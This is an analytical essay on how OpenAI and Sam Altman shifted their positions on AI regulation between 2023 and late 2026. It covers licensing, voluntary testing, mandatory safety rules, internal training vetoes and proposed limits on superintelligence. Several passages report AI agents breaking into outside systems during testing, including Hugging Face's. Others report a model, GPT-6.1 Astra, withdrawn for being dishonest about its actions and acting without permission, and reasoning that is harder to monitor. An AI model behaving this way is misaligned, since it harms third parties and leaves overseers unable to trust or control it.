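Altman sounded more cautious about regulation by the end of 2023. The day before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November, he said that current technology didn't need heavy regulation. He added that "maybe we do want some collective global supervision" once a model could match the output of a whole company, and then a whole country (Mollman, 2023). In February 2024 he told a minister from the United Arab Emirates that it was very hard to get regulatory ideas right "in a vacuum" (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*).

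He still wanted an agency that May. On the All-In podcast, he proposed an international body to make sure the most powerful systems had reasonable safety testing, but said he was "super nervous about regulatory overreach". Business Insider reported that he preferred an agency to inflexible laws because AI was changing so quickly. According to Recall's automatic summary of the episode, he also criticised proposals for compulsory government audits before deployment. If the summary is accurate, he was objecting to something close to prior approval a year before the hearing, but an automatic summary is poor evidence on such a fine point.

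OpenAI's clearest early opposition to an American bill was a letter of 21 August 2024 from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the California state senator Scott Wiener. Kwon opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols. In the letter, which did not mention licensing, he argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, since it had the expertise to deal with threats such as chemical and nuclear weapons (OpenAI, 2024). He also warned that the bill could drive engineers out of California and weaken the United States against China.

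Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was nearly fair, because although Kwon objected to putting the state's attorney general and a new state board in charge, he did not dispute the safety duties. OpenAI seemed willing to accept binding federal rules, but the three bills in Congress that Kwon said it supported would not have required much of it. As Kwon described them, they would have backed the federal AI Safety Institute, research resources and education.

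In September 2024, Altman told Oprah Winfrey that the government should start working out how to test AI systems for safety "like we do for aircraft or new medicines", Quartz reported. He didn't say whether failing a test should stop an AI system's release, as it can for aircraft and medicines, but the comparison was odd if he already thought requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

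The position had changed by 13 March 2025, when Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the White House proposals for its AI Action Plan. He proposed that companies keep the government informed about risks and capabilities on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" in return for relief from the 781 AI bills he said state legislators had already introduced that year. Participants would also get liability protections, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, and he gave SB 1047 as an example. The government could still coordinate technical standards for testing models, but it could not require companies to submit to the tests. The previous August, Kwon had asked for federal regulation in place of California's. Lehane also wanted to displace state rules, but he wanted the federal scheme to be optional.

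Altman spoke about regulation twice more before the hearing. The first time was in an interview at the TED conference on 11 April, transcribed by The Singju Post. According to machine-made notes by Coconote, he supported external safety tests but moved away from the idea of a single government safety agency. On 24 April he told privacy professionals in Washington that "dynamic response is the only way to responsibly figure out the right guardrails", according to The Record's *Sam Altman*. He was discussing privacy, where he still wanted some new rules. TechTarget's *AI tests limits of data privacy regulation* (2025) reports that he thought society would need a framework for confidential conversations with AI "relatively soon".

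### What had Altman learned?

Altman offered his own explanation at the May 2025 hearing. He told Senator Schatz that "as I have learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid that policy could go too far, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*. This fits his gradual move from the confident proposal of May 2023 to worries about overreach a year later. He had also dealt with regulators in many more countries by then, and he told Senator Schmitt that OpenAI's releases took longer to reach Europe.

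But Altman did not say what he had learned, and Schatz did not ask. He said he feared "really bad consequences" from policy that went too far, and a late release in Europe, though it hurts OpenAI and its customers, is hardly one of those. He also could not have learned from a failed American licensing scheme for AI, because the United States had never had one.

His fear of overreach does not explain the change by itself either, because he had the same fear in May 2024 and still wanted an international agency. Something else must have persuaded him that a badly run approval process was more dangerous than none, or that the government could not run one well. He may have had good reasons, but he did not give them to the committee.

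### A new president and a different chairman

The political explanation is better documented. In August 2024, Kwon praised President Biden's executive order on AI. Less than seven months later, Lehane opened his submission with a line from the Trump order that had replaced Biden's, then quoted Vice President Vance. He wrote that Americans' freedom to benefit from AGI needed protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". That month he told Fox Business that the administration had been "incredibly accessible" (*OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*).

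OpenAI clearly chose its words to suit the administration in power, as most companies do. It is harder to tell whether the company also chose its policy that way. A voluntary partnership was about the most federal oversight the new administration seemed likely to accept, so a company that still wanted licensing might also have proposed one.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, contrasted the two hearings and asked what had changed. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in his newsletter that Altman, at a main guess, was doing his best to represent his business and fit in with the mood, which was very different from two years earlier. Cruz, the committee's chairman, did a lot to set that mood. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, noted in an analysis that he now appeared to oppose testing and certification measures that the same committee had approved the year before. Altman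 wanted permits, exports and preemption from Senate Republicans. Asking for a licensing agency would have annoyed Cruz and had almost no chance of success.

This explains why Altman might have kept quiet about licensing, but he went further and condemned prior approval, which neither party was pressing on him that day. Republican senators had lost interest in it, and Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anybody on his side of the committee was proposing "European style preapproval".

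The election can explain only part of the change, which began before it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while Biden was president, and Altman was publicly nervous about overreach six months before Trump won. Trump's return can explain the voluntary scheme of March 2025 and the tone of the hearing, but by then OpenAI had been talking less about licences for more than a year.

### Did licensing suit OpenAI in 2023 and hurt it in 2025?

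OpenAI had much more money at stake in 2025. It had announced Stargate in January, and investors have to commit money to such projects years before anyone has trained the models that will use them. If officials could refuse to approve a model, investors would face a risk they could neither measure nor control. The Boston Globe's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress* reports that all four executives urged lawmakers to streamline policy for AI projects and fundraising.

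That is a strong motive, but OpenAI was already a business in 2023. Perrigo put Microsoft's investment at $13 billion, so Altman already had reason to dislike rules that would delay a product. The commitments had grown by 2025. No public document shows an investor asking OpenAI to drop licensing, or Altman worrying that a licence would deter investors.

Some critics thought the licence itself would help OpenAI's business. In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, Bryson (2023), a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, accused the company of wanting the government to help it "corner a market" without making its products safer. Marcus had warned the senators about this kind of regulatory capture, but Bryson also claimed that OpenAI intended it. Bryson added that one reader had questioned whether asking for government regulation could really be anti-government.

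OpenAI had a reasonable reply to the charge. In their superintelligence post, Altman and his co-founders said that companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold should be free of burdens such as licences and audits. In November 2023 Altman said he did not want regulators to go after start-ups, or OpenAI to benefit from "regulatory capture". The proposed limit on yearly progress also counts against the charge, because it would have restricted whoever was in front and given companies further behind time to catch up.

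Part of the charge still stands, because a rival about to cross the threshold would have needed a licence. The charge could also explain the reversal. A licence protects its holder less once several competitors can afford one too, and it cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its model for anyone to download. In 2025 Altman told the committee that OpenAI, Google and others had the best models in the world. But an explanation that fits both asking for licensing and opposing it is hard to test, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI made this calculation in either year.

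Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, described a simpler pattern in Perrigo's article, in which OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety work, then objected when anyone proposed making that work a legal minimum. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented on the Act at the request of policymakers and supported its goals. Leufer's description fits the record quite well, since OpenAI supported a licence for models that did not exist yet but resisted a European law and a Californian bill that were close to taking effect. If he was right, there is less of a change to explain. But his theory does not explain the word "disastrous", since no federal licensing bill was about to pass in May 2025.

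### DeepSeek and the cost of waiting

Prior approval uses up a larger share of a narrower lead. If officials take three months to approve a model, American developers use up an eighth of a two-year lead but half of a six-month lead. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 could therefore have made a previously tolerable delay intolerable. Lehane made a related argument to the White House, writing that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

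OpenAI's other statements suggest DeepSeek mattered less. Lehane thought DeepSeek's new model was at best as good as several American ones, and Altman told Cruz that the model's release was not a huge deal. Kwon had already warned about Chinese competition in August 2024, five months before the alarm over DeepSeek, and Altman had warned of the same thing when he asked for licensing. DeepSeek gave OpenAI a vivid example for an argument it was already making. It may have strengthened the company's preference for voluntary rules, but it came too late to have caused the opposition to SB 1047.

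### Had gradual release shown that models were manageable?

Altman would have had an honest reason to want less state control if two years of iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of releasing tools early, had gone better than he expected. As one example, he told Senator Klobuchar that OpenAI had worried its models would cause "a bunch of problems" if they were not completely accurate, but that users turned out to be smart about when to rely on them.

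The method itself can't explain the change, because OpenAI already believed in it when Altman asked for licensing. An OpenAI employee told European officials on 31 March 2023, less than seven weeks before Altman's testimony, that "learning by operating" was of great importance. Only the method's results could have changed his mind, but those results came from chatbots, and he had wanted to license future systems far more capable than the ones people were using. Two fairly calm years with chatbots provide little evidence about a system that can do the work of a whole company.

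Altman's general attitude to mistakes seems to have changed. In 2023, he and his co-founders wrote that society could not just react to superintelligence, because the first serious failure might be too late to correct. In April 2025, he told the privacy conference that the right thing was to watch the new wave and "respond very quickly as the problems emerge". Reacting to problems is more defensible for privacy than for superintelligence, but *Chris Anderson interviews Sam Altman at TED 2025* quotes him expressing a broader belief, that society works out how to get technology right over time, "with some big mistakes along the way". That fairly describes cars and electricity, but it is reassuring about advanced AI only if society can recover from the mistakes.

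Altman still saw a role for outside checks on powerful models. In September 2026 he told Axios that working closely with government safety institutes would become more important as models became more capable, though he was talking about voluntary reviews (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

### How much did Cruz's question matter?

Senators asked Altman about regulation differently in 2023 and 2025. In 2023, Senator Kennedy invited him to name the reforms he would make if he were in charge, which drew out the most regulation he could support. In 2025, Cruz asked how harmful it would be to the race if the United States followed the European Union and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process". He had just said that European standards killed the continent's technology industry. His question invited Altman to condemn the worst version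 of regulation, since hardly anyone defends a process described as heavy-handed.

Altman also spent most of his answer to Cruz on computing power, training data and products that people want to use. He didn't explain why testing a few very capable models before release would be disastrous. A few minutes later, when Schatz asked him more neutrally whether self-regulation was sufficient, Altman said no. The word "disastrous" alone therefore deserves little weight.

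But the wording cannot explain the whole change. Lehane chose his own words when he proposed a voluntary scheme in March, and Altman could have told Cruz that he opposed a heavy-handed process but still supported a narrow one. Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI's Sam Altman goes to Washington to talk AI* that senators pushed back little on Altman's change of position. None of them asked whether he still wanted the agency he had proposed in 2023.

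### What evidence of motive is missing?

OpenAI had stopped promoting licences well before Trump returned to office, DeepSeek alarmed investors and OpenAI announced Stargate, so none of these can explain why it stopped. All three happened in the same month, between Kwon's letter and Lehane's submission, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered most to the voluntary scheme. Political convenience and the need for capital seem the most likely reasons for the move to that scheme, since OpenAI's language followed the government so closely and its spending plans had grown so much. Altman's growing doubts about regulators are a plausible reason for the earlier drift, and they could well have been sincere.

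Better evidence probably exists. Perrigo could date OpenAI's European lobbying because the Commission released records of its meetings under freedom-of-information rules. Similar records of OpenAI's talks with the Biden and Trump administrations might show when the company stopped raising licences in private. Drafts of Lehane's submission, or the board's discussions of it, might show whether anyone at the company argued for keeping a binding rule. OpenAI's risk warnings to Stargate's investors would also help, particularly if they mentioned licensing.

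## Have the companies since asked for binding rules or returned to the warning?

OpenAI has done both, but it has not revived Altman's 2023 licensing proposal. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, and Altman began saying publicly that people could lose control of AI. That June he was reportedly still lobbying against requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model, and none of the company's later proposals clearly includes such a requirement.

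The main requests fall at different points on a scale from voluntary testing to licensing:

| Date | Request | Who would impose it | Could a government stop a release? | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | More money and scientists for federal testing | Nobody; developers would take part by choice | No | Voluntary testing |
| 9 September 2026 | Mandatory tests, independent assessment, monitoring and incident reports | Congress | Unclear | Binding duties, short of approval |
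| Mid-September 2026 | Outside evaluators with access to AI companies | The companies | No | Voluntary external evaluation |
| 28 September 2026 | A written safety argument before frontier training continues | Company executives | No | Approval inside the company |
| 30 November 2026 | Limits on superintelligence, and proof of safeguards at each capability threshold | Developers, through common standards | Only if governments made the standards law | Close to prior approval in content, voluntary in form |

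### From power lines to catastrophic risk

Three months after the hearing, OpenAI was still asking for much the same things as Altman had. In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". It compared this to trying to win the Space Race with California's aerospace companies tangled in state regulations. In October, OpenAI (2025) concentrated on energy in its reply to a request for information from the White House science office. It called state-by-state processes one of the biggest barriers to building energy infrastructure for AI and praised the Department of Energy for streamlining them.

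Ten days later OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). According to Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025), the company warned that superintelligent systems could pose catastrophic risks. It recommended shared standards among the leading developers, and public oversight in proportion to what a model can do. OpenAI had again asked the government for infrastructure in one document and discussed the danger in another, partly because the White House had asked about other things. The same division left senators poorly informed in May.

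By June 2026 OpenAI had a detailed federal plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), which proposed a national framework based on the states' frontier AI laws. It also called for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that succeeded the AI Safety Institute. MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026) quotes the company as saying that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms".

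In Washington that week, Altman urged Congress to reject proposals that would make developers get federal approval before a public launch, according to unnamed people familiar with his message cited in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). He instead wanted more money for testing at the Commerce Department and more government scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. The sourcing is thin, but the message closely matches what he told Cruz.

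Altman reportedly wanted Congress to reject prior approval, which would have left officials with no authority to keep a model off the market even if they found a serious danger in it. There is a sensible argument for funding the testers first, because an agency without enough scientists would either hold models up for months or approve them without understanding them. But that is a reason to delay prior approval until the agency is ready rather than to reject it.

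### The September request

That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and other developers got into outside computer systems during testing, and in July OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links the incidents to OpenAI's new position.

OpenAI went to California first, asking the state to add rules to SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law, Fortune (2026) reported in late August. One addition OpenAI has described would require a developer to notify another organisation promptly in writing if the developer's model gets around that organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. Under that rule, OpenAI's own recent conduct would have required it to notify Hugging Face.

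The federal request came on 9 September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to act before it adjourned, and wanted the law to include:

- common tests and independent assessments of frontier models
- stronger cybersecurity
- clear rules for reporting incidents
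- shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their own successors

He also thought the government should require developers to monitor their models for misalignment, which he defined as pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. The frontier requirements would apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems.

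Lehane's plan for the White House eighteen months earlier had made cooperation optional, so he had reversed his position on whether the law should compel developers to do anything. The new plan restored some of what Altman had described to Senator Kennedy in 2023, including independent audits and rules that depend on a model's capabilities. It left out the licence and an explicit rule that a model must pass its tests before deployment.

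The plan is less clear about whether the government could stop a model. Lehane wanted governments to establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". If Congress turned such a bar into law, it could work like a limit on factory emissions, where the owner needs no approval to operate but breaks the law by exceeding the limit. That would be a binding rule that didn't require prior approval. If an official had to certify that a model met the bar before training could continue, the rule would require prior approval, and at an earlier stage than release. Lehane did not say which he meant. He promised that OpenAI would slow or stop when it could not make its own systems safe enough, but the company would make that judgement itself.

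Some coverage made OpenAI's request sound stronger than it was. Lehane said OpenAI had required its own model, GPT-6 Astra, to pass an alignment evaluation before the company used it more widely internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists compulsory evaluations of this kind, before deployment, among the things OpenAI wanted from Congress. Such a rule would be fairly close to Altman's 2023 proposal.

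OpenAI also changed its approach to the states, endorsing four more Californian bills, two of them about independent safety assessments and the people who carry them out. Lehane said that states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acted, though he still preferred a federal requirement for the assessments. He admitted that OpenAI had previously not endorsed some of the bills and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. That is a better explanation than Altman gave Senator Schatz in 2025, because Lehane named a development that others can investigate.

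Lehane also returned to the argument about worldwide adoption, which the executives had used at the hearing to support light rules. He wrote that people and governments will not adopt AI they do not trust, so strong safeguards are "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". Brad Smith had made a milder version of this point in his 2025 statement. OpenAI has used the adoption argument to support both light rules and strong safeguards, so the argument evidently does not settle how much regulation the United States should have.

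### Pacing the frontier

Three days after Lehane's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the improvement of their most capable models. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to have deep access to AI companies so they could check whether the companies were keeping their safety promises. Altman backed the idea for OpenAI as well, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Shares 2 Ways AI Progress Could Go Very Badly*.

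Evaluators like these can learn much more than a regulator who reads a published report. They may see a model months before the public does, and they may also see versions the company never releases. But under a voluntary arrangement they can't order the company to do anything, and the company can end their access. Altman's pledge was therefore a stronger form of the external testing he had described to Senator Hickenlooper in 2025, but it gave no government a say over a model's release.

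On 14 September, Altman explained that pacing would slow progress without stopping it, because monitoring and evaluation take time and money. He thought this worthwhile, and Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". This doesn't contradict his answer to Cruz, since a company can avoid recklessness without a regulator. But he was now recommending some delay, which he had treated mainly as a danger at the hearing.

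Altman said he would welcome a federal framework, but that developers did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting. The exemption matters because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking competition law. OpenAI had asked Congress for mandatory rules five days earlier, so it is fairer to take him at his word, even though a company hoping to avoid regulation might say the same thing.

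### Who can veto a training run?

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, sounds more like a demand for regulation. The company wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks, and developers use it to make agents more capable. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, but OpenAI conceded that it could not yet make one as rigorous for AI.

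In those industries an outside regulator can usually reject the argument, whereas under OpenAI's guidelines executives can. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time.

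This is prior approval by the company instead of the government. It applies during training, so it could catch a dangerous model earlier than OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft, which reviews models before release. In 2023 Altman had wanted the law to set standards for this stage, and OpenAI was now trying to write some for itself. The weakness is that the people with the veto work for the company that a delay would hurt.

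The veto still has some value. In the same week OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes reporting that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead on tasks without asking permission. He thought the cancellation left Anthropic in a strong position, so OpenAI had given something up. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will withhold a model with known faults, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a profitable, popular model whose faults were open to argument.

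Mowshowitz also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a standards body by early 2027. The same post describes a paper in which people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere warned that automated AI research might be imminent and could cause humanity to lose control over the future. They called on the government to get a clear view of the situation quickly. This is a request for information, so it falls near the voluntary-testing end of the scale unless Congress made disclosure compulsory. The paper does not commit Microsoft to a policy, but the Microsoft employees who signed it were addressing a subject that Smith had left out of his testimony.

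### How Altman now describes losing control

At the hearing, Altman answered Senator Fetterman's question about the singularity with a general call for humility and caution. In a post on 14 September 2026, quoted in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026), he wrote that AI progress could go very badly in two ways. The first was that people could lose control of the future to AI. He called this "unacceptable" and said safety techniques had to stay ahead of what models can do. The second was that one person, company or country could use a very powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else.

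He repeated the warning to the UN Security Council on 23 September. "We could lose control of the future to AI," he said, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports that he said AI might develop too quickly for people to understand what was happening or step in when they needed to. He had described this process to Fetterman, but without saying what could go wrong.

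insider.gr's *Νέο «καμπανάκι» Άλτμαν για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that he had also recently called the risk of AI causing human extinction quite serious. He had signed a statement about that risk in 2023. By these measures, his warnings of September 2026 were plainer than anything he told the Senate at either hearing. He also now put loss of control first, where in his July 2025 talk to bankers it had come second.

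He remained optimistic, telling the Council that AI could bring a new renaissance, but he cautioned against both blind optimism and "doomerism". He also rejected the claim that competition left developers no choice. He said companies had slowed down on their own before, and that beating a rival was no reason to make rash decisions.

### What did he ask the United Nations to do?

Altman asked for little compared with the risks he warned about. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He said governments accountable to their people had to shape those decisions, which would take international cooperation. Amodei was more specific. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted common standards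 for testing models, ways to verify them, and an international system for reporting serious incidents.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made the strongest request. He asked for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also told the Security Council not to accept that companies are trapped in a race, which he said "is not a law of nature" (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Altman agreed with him about the race, and in 2023 had himself wanted licences and an international authority.

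The American government would have resisted such an authority. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted international work to focus on sharing good practice. Altman offered only a principle, and he may have thought a bold proposal pointless, as he may have done in front of Cruz. That excuse is weaker this time because his audience was open to binding rules. The French foreign minister wanted an international framework, China's ambassador wanted stronger regulation, and the British foreign secretary said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies.

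### A limit on superintelligence

Altman went further on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Greg Brockman, now the company's president, argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Their first principle was to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Their second was that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

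Altman called this "not a natural position for me to be excited about" in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It is also a bigger concession than pacing, because developers who only slow down still eventually build the same systems, whereas a limit could keep some systems from being built for as long as people cannot supervise them.

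To set the thresholds, the essay proposes using perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a better model scores lower. Formally, for a text of *N* words in which the model gave the *i*-th word the probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the perplexity is

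exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*).

Perplexity is convenient for setting an exact threshold because it falls fairly smoothly as developers train larger models. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI also calculates its published figures on internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

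The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI's tests had already found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A strict test could therefore delay the company's next model.

Like the prior approval that Altman rejected in 2025, the second principle would require a developer to prove something before going on. Whether it amounts to prior approval depends on who would judge the proof. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, presents the plan as an agreement between AI laboratories, and Diario TI points out that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. If a federal agency judged the proof, this would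 be prior approval, and stricter than the version Cruz asked about because it would apply to development as well as release. If the developers judged one another, it would be a voluntary pact. The essay's language about developers "working together" on common standards suggests a voluntary pact, although Lehane had written in September that industry standards should complement mandatory federal ones.

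Amodei had asked for binding rules in a plan published a few hours earlier. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that he wanted Congress to let the government halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Diario TI adds that public agencies or licensed third parties would test models and could block their training or deployment. Altman called for that power in 2023 and opposed it in 2025, but Amodei, a competitor with similar commercial worries, was prepared to accept it.

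### Does OpenAI gain from the rules it wants?

Some observers suspect that the new requests are partly commercial. One expert told Fortune that OpenAI's aims in California might include preventing a catastrophe, but doubted that this was its only aim. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that he thought many of the safety concerns were "very genuinely held", and that companies like OpenAI were vulnerable to cheaper competitors. A September report from Mozilla had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Rules that raised the cost of open-weight models would help OpenAI.

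OpenAI's position on exports fits this suspicion best. The company has backed three bills to tighten export controls, the Business Times reports. They would require closer tracking of Nvidia's chips, restrict the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. At the hearing, Altman had emphasized spreading American technology more than restricting it. The bills would set binding rules that a government could use to stop a sale, but chip and equipment makers would bear most of the direct cost, and OpenAI's Chinese competitors would lose computing power.

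The commercial explanation is less convincing for the safety rules. Lehane wanted to exempt developers far from the frontier and warned Congress not to turn frontier safety into a policy against open-weight models. He said most of those models compete on cost and control. These requests would not help OpenAI if it mainly wanted to hobble cheap competitors. The compulsory monitoring and outside assessments would apply to OpenAI and a few companies of similar size, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI would have been among the first to send the notices it wanted California to require.
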